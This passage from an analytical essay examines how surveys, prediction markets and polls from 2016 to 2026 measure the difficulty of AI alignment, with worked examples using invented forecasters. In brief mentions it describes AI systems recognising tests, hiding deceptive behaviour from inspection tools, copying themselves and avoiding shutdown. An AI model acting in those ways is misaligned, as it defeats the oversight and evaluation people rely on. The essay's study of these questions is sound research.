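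The calculation takes the 57% as given. Critics have questioned whether AI Impacts' respondents represent the field at all, and Grace replied to them in the *FAQ* in October 2025. Some critics thought that many people had skipped questions or dropped out. Grace says some questions have few answers because they were randomly assigned to only some respondents. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey.

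Another objection is that people worried about AI are more willing to take part. To limit this, AI Impacts again kept its invitations vague, offered $50 and sent several reminders. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but thinks there are too few of them to matter much. AI Impacts also checked the answers of respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

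This answer works well for the extinction questions but only partly for the difficulty item, because people who have barely thought about AI risk could agree with everyone else about extinction but disagree about the research. Response rates also varied between groups. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. Industry researchers might better understand the trade-offs of aligning a product, so their underrepresentation could affect a difficulty rating even if it doesn't affect the extinction median.

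Grace also defends the survey by comparing it with a more recent one by O'Donovan and colleagues. That survey had 53% more respondents, but its response rate was 4%, and it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts' sample does look considerably better on response rate and exclusions.

The weaknesses that Grace concedes are mostly about prediction. Experts' forecasts are inconsistent when the framing changes, some bias in who responds is hard to eliminate, and it is not entirely clear which "extremely bad outcomes" people have in mind. Some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction, so calling the results a "risk of extinction" can be misleading. Calling the difficulty ratings "the difficulty of alignment" can mislead in the same way, but the *FAQ* does not discuss the Russell items. A better sample would not fix this, because respondents would still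 be answering the same ambiguous question.

### Whether the question still meant the same thing

The same wording may have meant different things to respondents in 2016 and 2023, because AI changed a great deal in between. In 2016, a researcher asked to imagine "highly advanced AI" might have pictured a program that learns to play games by maximising a score, which fits Russell's language of utility functions quite well. By October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT launched, many people probably took the phrase to mean language models.

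This could have pushed the ratings either way. Russell warns that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", but a chatbot can often work out what someone wants from a badly worded request, which might make the problem look easier. However, anyone who had watched a chatbot invent facts or ignore its instructions had new evidence that controlling such systems is difficult.

The share answering "harder" or "much harder" rose from 33% to 57% in the 2022 survey, which closed in early August, almost four months before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT therefore can't explain the rise. But researchers knew about large language models well before the public did, and the models could have changed their understanding of the question before 2022. The share was 57% again in 2023, though opposite effects could have cancelled out that year.

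The "other problems in AI" used for comparison had also changed. As researchers solve the easier problems, the remaining ones should be harder on average, which would tend to lower the relative difficulty rating of a problem that stayed the same. Alignment's rating rose instead, which makes a real change of opinion somewhat more likely, though researchers may also have begun comparing alignment with different things, such as the engineering work of training larger models.

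Different people also answered each time, and the 2023 survey drew on more venues. Grace and colleagues found that 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had similar opinions to the rest, but their published comparison covers the dates of AI milestones, not the Russell items. In 2022, AI Impacts recontacted people who had completed the 2016 survey to compare the same researchers over time. For the difficulty item, that comparison would show whether individuals had changed their answers or people with different views had entered the field, but the main reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys do not include it.

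It is therefore unknown how much of the rise since 2016 reflects new opinions about the same problem. Grace led another survey in 2024 with almost the same questions, but AI Impacts still listed its results as "coming soon" in June 2026.

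## Tournaments, prediction platforms and markets, 2022 to 2026

Forecasting sites have asked more directly than the surveys of AI researchers whether anyone will solve alignment. The answers range from 1% to 35%, but the questions have such different deadlines and definitions of a solution that most of this range probably has little to do with difficulty. Two research projects involving experienced forecasters produced more careful estimates, but of the chance of catastrophe, not of how hard alignment is.

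### Why a solution is hard to recognise

Alignment researchers have no test that most of them would accept as proof of a solution. A system that behaves well in every test may be aligned, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. The difference might appear only after people have given the system real power. Even several years without a disaster would leave doubts about a more capable successor.

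Anyone who writes a forecasting question about alignment therefore has to choose a proxy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because good proxies are "elusive" and partly because it takes a long time to find out who was right.

Proxies can differ from what a question is meant to measure, even on ordinary topics. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power. Its rules counted him as out of power if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which might technically include being stuck in a lift for half an hour.

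Proxies for alignment are often easy to count but hard to interpret. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, a contest essay from April 2022, discusses forecasts of how many AI safety papers will be published. The forecasts come from Metaculus, a site where volunteers post probabilities and are scored for accuracy. A keyword search had found 560 papers for the year from January 2021. Forecasters expected an average of at least twice that many per year over the next five years, but their ten-year total was less than twice their five-year total, so taken literally they expected the field to shrink. The essay suggests instead that researchers' vocabulary will change and the keyword search will miss their papers. It also warns against treating the number of papers as a measure of progress.

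Another Metaculus question, on whether a leading AI lab would have no internal safety team, had resolved Yes for 2026 by June of that year. But a lab might lack such a team because it thinks alignment is easy, spreads the work across other teams, or doesn't care.

Another problem is that nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction. Suppose Erik thinks researchers have a 10% chance of solving alignment before AGI arrives, and that if they fail, there is an 80% chance that AGI kills everyone. Out of 100 futures, he expects researchers to succeed in 10, people to survive without a solution in 18, and nobody to survive in the other 72. If he only cares about money he will be alive to spend, he can ignore those 72, and a bet on extinction is worth nothing to him. A bet on success wins in 10 of the remaining 28 futures, so he should pay up to about 36 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar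 if researchers succeed, even though he puts the chance of success at 10%.

Traders can reduce this distortion by selling early. Someone who expects others to become more pessimistic can profit from the change in price long before anyone knows the truth, though the price then becomes partly a forecast of other people's opinions.

On Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money called mana, *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* let traders bet on explanations for humanity's survival. Traders got their stakes back after about a week. If humanity is still around in 2060, a moderator will reverse the refund and experts will grade each explanation from 0% to 100%. The market's creator thought earlier markets of this kind mainly showed the opinions of people willing to lock up their mana indefinitely, and hoped this design would work like a poll weighted by how much mana people were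 willing to spend. One trader objected that the refund removed any penalty for bad answers. Another thought it would be hard to identify the main reason for survival unless humanity only narrowly avoided disaster.

Four questions come close to asking whether anyone will solve alignment.

| Event | Latest available figure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announces by June 2027 that it has solved the core challenges | 1% (218 forecasters, June 2026) |
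| OpenAI states before 2030 that it knows how to align a superintelligence | 21% (12 traders, September 2025) |
| The control problem is solved before "weak" AGI | 1% (autumn 2024) |
| Experts agree on a clear safety plan within a year of AGI | 35% (10 traders, October 2025) |

All four figures mainly measure one of the seven meanings of "hard", which is whether alignment gets solved in time, so each depends on a deadline as well as on difficulty.

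### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". On 5 July, NMorrison (2023) turned this goal into a Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. The estimate was 1% in September 2025, with 215 forecasters, and still 1% in June 2026, with 218.

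A Yes requires OpenAI itself to find a solution to alignment, recognise it as one and announce it before July 2027, so the 1% is not the chance that alignment gets solved. The two forecasters below are invented and disagree about nearly everything.

| Estimate | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Someone solves the core challenges by the deadline | 40% | 4% |
| If so, OpenAI has the solution | 25% | 50% |
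| If OpenAI has it, the company announces it in time | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of a Yes | 1% | 1% |

Farah is very optimistic about the research, but she doubts that OpenAI will find a solution first or announce it publicly. Gus thinks a solution in time is very unlikely. Neither considers that the question could also resolve Yes if OpenAI wrongly announced that it had succeeded.

The 1% forecast is inconsistent with believing both that OpenAI will probably have a solution by mid-2027 and that it will probably announce one. Forecasters had good reasons to doubt each part. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after setting the goal. It also wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that being able to align and control superintelligent systems "requires more technical work".

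The probability is very different when the deadline and the kind of statement required change. The 21% in the table comes from Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align*, which has a deadline of the end of 2029. OpenAI must claim with more than 95% confidence that its existing techniques would work, not just that they are a good enough bet. A remark by one of its leaders in an interview is enough if no other senior leader disagrees. A plan in which each generation of AI researchers aligns a slightly smarter one also counts if the leaders are unanimously 95% confident in it.

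The 95% threshold makes this one of the few questions with an explicit standard of reliability, but many people would consider a 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence far too high to call the problem solved. The market had only 12 traders, so the 21% is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

Traders in a companion Manifold market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, bet on whether the company will admit after 2027 that it lacks a solution. In July 2025 the market had 24 traders and a price of 23%. Taken at face value, the two markets' prices leave at least a 56% chance that OpenAI makes neither statement. Traders apparently expected silence, vagueness or disagreement among its leaders, none of which would show whether alignment is hard. The 23% also looks too low, because the market would resolve Yes if OpenAI said that the problem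 is unsolved but a solution is a few years away. OpenAI's remark about "more technical work" already comes close to that.

Two other markets closed years early. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* depended on the opinion of Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. One trader asked whose list of "core technical challenges" counted, since OpenAI might treat as political something that Yudkowsky considered technical, and the creator chose Yudkowsky's list. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* left the creator to decide what counted as significant. Both markets were about research, but they resolved No in May 2024 because OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up in a reorganisation.

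### Solved before AGI, or sufficient by 2029

According to *AI safety and timelines*, Metaculus forecasters in April 2022 gave a 10% chance that the control problem would count as solved before the first AGI. The control problem is broader than alignment because it also covers ways of restricting what an AI can do. A solution that arrived after AGI but before superintelligence would be too late to count.

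By autumn 2024, a Metaculus page by the user Haifisch listed the question at 1%. Forecasters had also moved up the expected deadline, the arrival of "weak" AGI, which is a single system that can pass four tests including a text-based Turing test. In 2022 they expected it in 2037. By autumn 2024 they expected it in April 2028, which cut the expected time remaining from 15 years to about three and a half.

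If a solution was equally likely to arrive in any year, a 10% chance over 15 years is about 0.7% a year, or 2.4% over three and a half years. The shorter deadline could therefore explain most of the fall from 10% to 1%, even if no forecaster decided that the problem was harder. It could explain all of the fall if forecasters thought a solution would need many years of accumulated research. This rough calculation ignores uncertainty about the date of AGI, and the forecasters may have been different people. But anyone citing the fall as evidence of growing pessimism about alignment research would first have to remove the effect of the deadline. By October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027, leaving less than two years.

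In 2022, forecasters gave a 59% chance that the creation of superintelligent AI would turn out well. If only 10% of futures included a solution before AGI, at least 49% had a good outcome without one. This estimate is rough because the two questions have different conditions, but many forecasters apparently thought that a solution could come later, that something short of a solution would be enough, or that none was necessary.

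In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), forecasters predict what share of experts will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. The median forecast was 29.8% in March 2025, 30.6% in July and 40.6% in September. By June 2026 it had fallen to 19.8%, with 37 forecasters.

These figures are predicted shares of experts, not probabilities. Someone who is certain that a fifth of the experts will be satisfied should answer 20%, even if they think the satisfied experts are wrong. "Sufficient" could mean good enough for the AI systems of 2029 or good enough for superintelligence, and an expert could easily say yes to one and no to the other. The median halved between September 2025 and June 2026 while the number of forecasters rose by only two, so a few forecasters changing their minds may have had a large effect.

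### Yudkowsky's market on good outcomes

Yudkowsky created the Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where traders bet on what the reason will be if the outcome is okay. An outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value of the best attainable future and people now alive don't die or suffer some other awful fate. The market had 593 traders in February 2026. The table compares its leading options with an earlier snapshot, when it had 559 traders.

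| Reason for the okay outcome | 559 traders | 593 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Something simple just works, such as training a model on human data and rewarding it for being nice | 17% | 19% |
| Progress is gradual enough for earlier discoveries to keep later experiments safe | 8% | 18% |
| Something wonderful that no option describes well | 8% | 16% |
| Alignment on the first critical try is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 15% | 9% |
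| AI systems successfully do the alignment research | 13% | 9% |
| Humanity delays AI and solves alignment through a tremendous effort | 5% | 6% |
| A new, easier-to-align kind of AI overtakes deep learning | 9% | 6% |

These options separate causes that the Russell items combine. In February 2026, the two options closest to alignment being unexpectedly easy totaled 28%, gradual progress was at 18%, and tremendous effort was at 6%. If the prices reflect what traders believe, they thought any success was much more likely to come from alignment being easy than from a tremendous effort.

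They may still have thought alignment was hard, because a pessimist can also have reason to bid up the easy options. Suppose Hana gives a 20% chance that alignment is easy and an 80% chance that it is hard. She expects an okay outcome 90% of the time if it is easy and 5% of the time if it is hard. Her total chance of an okay outcome is 22%, of which 18 points come from the easy case. So if the outcome is okay, she should put about 82% on ease as the reason.

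The prices also don't measure how likely an okay outcome is. A price of 19% for "Something simple just works" implies an overall chance of about 2% if the chance of an okay outcome is 10%, and about 17% if that chance is 90%.

The definition of "okay" also matters. One commenter thought that alignment would be necessary but that capturing 20% of the attainable value would be much harder. On that view, if an aligned AI gave humanity a pleasant future on a modest scale, the outcome would not count as okay.

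Yudkowsky warned that listing fifteen stories about how things could go well may make a good outcome sound likelier than it is, because people tend to give a category more total probability when it is split into many parts and the alternative is left whole. He described this as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, which critics accused Carlsmith of committing. The same tendency could affect the totals inside the market, which has several options in which alignment is easy and only one that describes a tremendous effort.

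The prices are also easily distorted. One trader reported buying the option about an AI with strange motivations up from 1% to 8%, reasoning that many superintelligences might happen to want something good. Another said they bet mainly to bring ideas to the attention of people who influence research. In the earlier snapshot, a sarcastic option about Reality being impressed by long lists of good outcomes stood at 3%, above several serious options. A trader who had bought too much of one option blamed the awkward mechanics of betting for and against options, and someone made a copy of the market that let traders bet against individual options. The market closes in 2200, so few traders can expect to collect any winnings. The price of the gradual-progress option more than doubled between the snapshots, while the number of traders rose by only 34.

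Another market shows how much the options matter. Rob Bensinger complained that Yudkowsky's options were long and overlapping, and sorted them with short tags. Traders in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome* bet on which tags would be true. In May 2026, with 25 traders, "Huge alignment effort" was at 49%, "Slow and gradual capability gains in AI" at 48%, "Alignment relatively easy" at 41%, "Alignment unnecessary" at 14% and "Alignment extra hard" at 3%.

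Traders put the option crediting a great effort at 6% in Yudkowsky's market and the tag for it at 49% in the tag market three months later. They may not have changed their minds, because the two markets count effort differently. Yudkowsky's option combines effort with a long delay and has to beat every other explanation. In the tag market, several tags can be true at once, so effort counts even if it only contributes to success. People who quote either number as the share of good futures that depend on hard work should say whether effort has to be the best explanation or only a contributing one.

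"Huge" is also vague, though Manifold's *If a huge alignment effort is part of the reason*, a market with only four traders, has a useful definition. A developer must be willing to give up a two-year lead in capabilities for the sake of alignment. A global project that took as long as it needed would count, but safety training added to a company's ordinary product would not, even if it worked perfectly. The definition measures willingness to sacrifice, which is closer to lost competitive advantage than to the amount of work a solution requires.

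### A market for AI models to judge

In Peter McCluskey's Manifold market, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, traders bet on whether leading AI researchers and leading AIs will have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. McCluskey will settle the market one year after Metaculus decides that AGI has arrived, mainly by putting a prepared prompt to three leading AI models. If AGI has not arrived by 2050, traders get their stakes back, so the market's 35% probability is conditional on AGI arriving by then.

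Under the prompt, the models must determine whether at least 90% of the leading AI developers have agreed on a plan, taking into account people and AIs who have helped create the most capable systems, as well as leaders of reputable safety organisations. "Safe" refers to the risk of large-scale death. At least two thirds of well-informed people must think the plan's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and there must be little reason to expect a delay for more safety research to help. A "clear" plan must be about as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the Moon landing, or as Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, was in May 2020. The vague safety assurances AI companies gave in 2024 would not qualify.

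McCluskey also plans to check the models' answers against discussions among human experts and to look for falling estimates of AI risk on prediction markets. He won't trade in the market. The prompt includes an instruction to interpret the wording as people would have in March 2025, which should limit drift in meaning.

These rules are unusually careful, but they measure agreement as much as difficulty. Alignment could be technically easy while more than a tenth of developers reject the plan for commercial reasons, and developers could all agree on a plan that fails. The method is least reliable in the most important case, when an AI is badly misaligned, because that AI might be one of the judges or might have shaped the expert discussions used to check the judges.

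The 35% is easy to reconcile with the much lower 1% for solving the control problem before weak AGI. McCluskey's market allows an extra year after AGI, during which AI could do much of the research. It also requires only a plan that experts accept, which may fall well short of a finished solution. The market had only ten traders, and Erik's reasoning applies to them too, since they can collect only if people survive that year.

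### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise with 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that it asked participants about the chances of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, along with dozens of shorter-run questions. The institute did not ask how hard alignment is. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI. The median domain expert gave 6% and 3%.

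The superforecasters' 0.38% doesn't establish that they think alignment is easy, because someone can expect AI to be badly misaligned and still think it very unlikely to cause extinction. Some participants argued that killing everyone would be logistically very difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Good Judgment's superforecasters also gave difficulty a much higher probability than catastrophe, assigning 58% to Carlsmith's difficulty premise but 1% to his whole argument.

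The participants most and least worried about AI disagreed sharply about extinction but agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If beliefs about alignment drive part of the disagreement about extinction, the indicators did not capture them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

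Accuracy so far also cannot show whom to believe. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that participants' accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

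The project's survey of the public produced its most useful result for interpreting other surveys. The institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it showed participants from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X".

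| Risk by 2100 | Percentage format | "1-in-X" format | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 to 1 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 to 1 |

This framing effect is nearly six orders of magnitude. The cause could be the format, the examples, or both, because the follow-up changed them together. The examples included a newborn's 1-in-10-million chance of becoming US president, which may have made very small numbers seem normal. Readers discussing the result suggested showing one group the same rare events as percentages and another group odds for common events only, which would separate the two explanations.

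An employee of the institute, commenting personally, expected the effect to be smaller among experts, who had mostly formed their views beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the critic who had raised the issue replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the format lowered experts' answers by four orders of magnitude instead of six, it would still completely change how people regard the risk.

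The answer format probably matters most for very small probabilities. People can easily picture both 35% and "1 in 3", which are about the same. But someone who thinks OpenAI will almost certainly not announce a solution might write 1% when asked for a percentage and "1 in 10,000" when asked for odds. The 1% on Metaculus is therefore better evidence that forecasters consider an announcement very unlikely than that they think its probability is exactly 1%.

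### What would change people's minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants were all domain experts, while nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

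The main forecast was again the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. The participants then looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. Most of these would resolve by 2030.

The worried group's best cruxes tended to concern alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' best ones concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group rated the difficulty of alignment, but their cruxes are indirect evidence about its role in their thinking. News that alignment was going well would give the worried group a reason to worry less. The sceptics already thought catastrophe very unlikely, and evidence about alignment research would do less to change their view than seeing a dangerous system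 would.

One of the few cruxes that mattered to both groups was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Even one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups by 2030, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The short-term questions they found therefore could not settle most of their disagreement.

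Timelines to powerful AI explained little of the disagreement. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, and how well society would respond. The question about goals comes closest to measuring failure by default. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group's median chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

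## Polls on whether alignment will be solved in time, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that alignment researchers generally did not think their field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. By early 2026, several researchers were saying publicly that alignment looked easier than they had expected. Opinion may have changed, but one person could also hold both views, because whether the field is on track to solve alignment also depends on when AGI arrives and how reliable an aligned system has to be.

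### The AE Studio survey

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, recruited almost all of its roughly 125 respondents by posting on LessWrong. It gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each respondent who had current grant funding for alignment work. These donations came to $3,720, so 93 respondents qualified.

The most common answer to the statement "Current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before we get to ..." was "somewhat disagree". The company's write-up shows the full distribution in a chart without percentages. The company also released the anonymised answers with the code for its *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can count the responses.

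Respondents to the survey reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) first gave their own views on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and later guessed what the alignment community as a whole believed. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they thought their colleagues were. A respondent can consistently expect significant progress and deny that the field is on track, because significant progress may still leave the problem unsolved when AGI arrives.

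One reader abandoned the questionnaire because it was long and asked about things that didn't seem worth answering, and suspected that it had mostly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and that the survey took around 15 minutes. These figures are good evidence that the respondents were really researchers, but they don't show that their views were typical. Respondents named employers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but nobody named DeepMind or MIRI, and researchers who read LessWrong may be more worried than those who don't.

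AE Studio now says on its website that under 10% of researchers in the field expect "today's methods" to be enough by the time AGI arrives. It gives no source, but the figure presumably comes from the 2024 survey. If so, "today's methods" are the methods of early 2024, and AE Studio has made the result stronger by changing "on track to solve" to "will solve". A low share of agreement also doesn't mean that everyone else disagreed, because respondents could choose the midpoint of the five-point scale.

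### Two dates in one answer

To judge the statement, a respondent has to compare when researchers will solve alignment with when AGI will arrive. Here are three invented researchers, each certain how long alignment will take.

| Researcher | Time alignment needs | Chance that AGI arrives sooner | Chance of a solution in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 15 years | 20% | 80% |
| Julia | 15 years | 70% | 30% |
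| Kofi | 30 years | 20% | 80% |

Ivan and Julia give the same estimate of how long alignment will take, but Ivan would agree that the field is on track and Julia would disagree. Kofi's estimate is twice as long as Ivan's, yet he would also agree, because he expects AGI much later than Ivan does.

The survey's separate item on AGI timing helps a little. Suppose Lena gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and gives researchers a 30% chance of solving alignment before it arrives. Out of 100 futures, she expects AGI to come first in 70. AGI arrives within five years in at most 20 of those. In the other 50 or more, alignment is still unsolved when AGI arrives after five years, so Lena must see at least a 50% chance that alignment takes longer than that. This figure is only a minimum, and the calculation needs probabilities, whereas AE Studio collected degrees of agreement. But most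 respondents who disagreed with both statements probably had similar probabilities in mind. If so, expecting AGI very soon was not the only reason for their pessimism.

The anonymised data would allow a better test of whether respondents' answers depend on when they expect AGI. If they do, those who expected AGI within five years should have disagreed more strongly than the rest that the field is on track. If the two groups answered alike, beliefs about the research itself probably matter more.

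The table also relies on the two dates being independent, which they may not be. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That AI can then work on aligning a superintelligence. Under this plan, faster AI progress brings both dates forward. Julia's 15 years might shrink to five if AGI comes early, which would make her 30% too low. AE Studio's respondents were less excited about approaches of this kind than about testing models and studying their internal workings, so many of them may not have counted on them in 2024.

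### "On track" as a complaint about the field

A researcher can think that alignment is manageable and still disagree with the statement, because they think too few people are working on the problem or that those people are working on the wrong things.

Suppose Marco thinks that alignment needs 5,000 person-years of work, that 200 people are doing it, and that AGI is 15 years away. At this rate the work will take 25 years, so he disagrees that alignment will be solved in time. With 1,000 people it would take five years, and he would agree. This assumes that the work divides neatly among people, which research rarely does. Marco's answer changes only because of the number of people working on the problem, which is equally hard in both cases.

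Other answers in the survey suggest that views like Marco's were common. Respondents generally disagreed that current research covers the range of plausible approaches well. In written comments, some said the field had poor coordination, no agreed strategy and no objective way to measure whether research was having an effect. These complaints are about how the field is run, much like Soares's complaint that it neglects the central problems.

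AE Studio interpreted the result the same way. Berg and colleagues concluded that the field should pursue more "neglected approaches", which they openly acknowledge is what the company does. That conclusion is reasonable if respondents disagreed because of the field's choice of research, but it doesn't follow if they disagreed because they expected AGI soon, since someone with very little time might prefer to put everything into the most developed methods.

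### Deliberately vague polls

In June and July 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to instil compassion for all sentient beings in AI systems, ran two rounds of quick polls on the Effective Altruism Forum. None of the poll statements were about how hard alignment is or whether anyone will solve it in time. But the organisers and voters discussed the wording publicly, and their comments show the effects of deliberately leaving a poll's terms undefined.

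*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers to spend two minutes on the first round. One statement was "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Developers shape the model's behaviour more directly in the later stage, post-training.

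Dawn Drescher, who answered the polls, pointed out that people mean very different things by alignment. Some want an AI built on a sophisticated theory of decision-making that nobody has yet worked out, while others only want one that acts roughly as a well-intentioned person would. Tidmarsh replied that "robust alignment" was a "deliberately vague term" and was "meant to incorporate your views about how hard alignment is".

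This makes the statement easier to answer, but it also makes the result harder to use. Suppose Nadia and Omar both believe that post-training can make a model behave well in 999 conversations out of 1,000, and that reducing failures to one in a billion would require changes to pretraining. Nadia thinks the first standard is robust enough, so she disagrees with the statement. Omar thinks robustness requires the second, so he agrees. They differ only about how reliable a system must be, but the poll would record a disagreement about pretraining.

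Opposite beliefs can also produce the same vote. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, called the poll's question the wrong one because he expected no current approach to work and thought any eventual solution would look completely different. Brazilek answered that this view belonged on the "disagree" side, together with the view that post-training is enough. So someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved and someone who thinks nobody has started on the right approach would both count as disagreeing. Another voter, who thought robust alignment had nothing to do with pretraining, neither agreed nor disagreed, but Tidmarsh suggested that this view amounted to strong disagreement.

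### The July polls and Grilo's objection

For the second round, CaML first showed 14 statements to a panel of 14 people, including the blogger Scott Alexander, the philosopher Jeff Sebo and Cameron Berg, who had co-written the AE Studio report. After the panel's feedback, it added explanatory notes and one more statement, then opened the polls to everyone. CaML told voters that predictions covered roughly the next two years unless otherwise stated, and that "% agree" meant how likely they thought a statement was to be true. This improved on AE Studio's scale, where "somewhat disagree" could mean either a 40% chance of success or a firm no, expressed mildly.

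CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports 1,444 votes on the 15 statements, or about 96 each, and scores the answers from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Public | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their internal workings | 84% agreed | Average +0.4 |
| Work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is making good progress and is on track | Average −2.0; 3 of 73 agreed | Leaned towards disagreement |
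| At the margin, work on s-risks matters more than work on existential risks | Average −1.2 | Average +1.2 |
| AI should have compassion among its promoted characteristics | 89% agreed | Not asked |

The first statement comes closest to the difficulty of alignment, because developers who can't see a model's deception will struggle to correct it. But it covers only whether deceptive AIs "will be able to" hide things, not how often or against how much effort. One panellist thought they would succeed only if developers trained them very hard against the tools or gave them great influence over training. Someone who fully agreed with that panellist could still vote yes, because hiding things would be possible.

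The second statement repeats AE Studio's phrase "on track" without naming a goal or a deadline. One voter commented that the answer "depends a lot on how good progress is defined".

CaML found a similar problem with the statement that divided the public most, which was that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. It suspected that people who agreed were comparing the attention this suffering gets with how much is at stake, while people who disagreed were comparing it with the attention most people would give it. Like "hard" in Grace and colleagues' question about "other problems in AI", "neglected" is only clear when compared with something.

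*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) introduced the second round of polls. Vasco Grilo, a regular commenter on the forum, wanted to take part but did not know how to answer. Grilo commented that the missing details mattered because the answers "could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on definitions". One statement was that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, will become useless because models recognise when someone is testing them. Grilo asked whether this meant 90%, 99% or 99.9% of benchmarks, which ones, and how useless. As a rule of thumb, Grilo would clarify each statement until Metaculus could publish it, and would otherwise put very little weight on the results.

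Another voter realised from an organiser's comment that they had misunderstood a statement, and had to change their answer "quite a lot". They found out only because they happened to read the comments, and most voters presumably kept their first interpretation.

Woodward accepted the concern but expected a trade-off between clarity and accessibility, and Grilo agreed that more detail would reduce participation. Quick polls can still be useful. CaML mainly wanted to start a discussion, and it received more than 100 comments, many of which explained how people had understood a statement. A Metaculus question is clearer, but its proxy may be weak evidence about alignment. Even long interviews leave some ambiguity. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a series of interviews with people in the field, found that interviewees "were often answering questions that were subtly different from each other".

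Vague polls make it easy to discover which words divide people, but they don't reliably measure how many people hold a particular view. Grilo thought repeating them might at least give some sense of how opinion changes. As with the AI Impacts surveys, that works only if respondents keep understanding the words in the same way.

Howie Lempel, commenting on the results, estimated that about five of the panel's 14 members worked primarily on animal welfare or digital sentience, and that at least two more were unusually focused on suffering. CaML had mentioned this bias at the end of its report and agreed to move the disclosure to the top. The bias probably matters most for the statements about suffering, but with only 14 people, a panel average of +0.4 is too close to zero to show a leaning on any subject.

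### A survey of safety leaders

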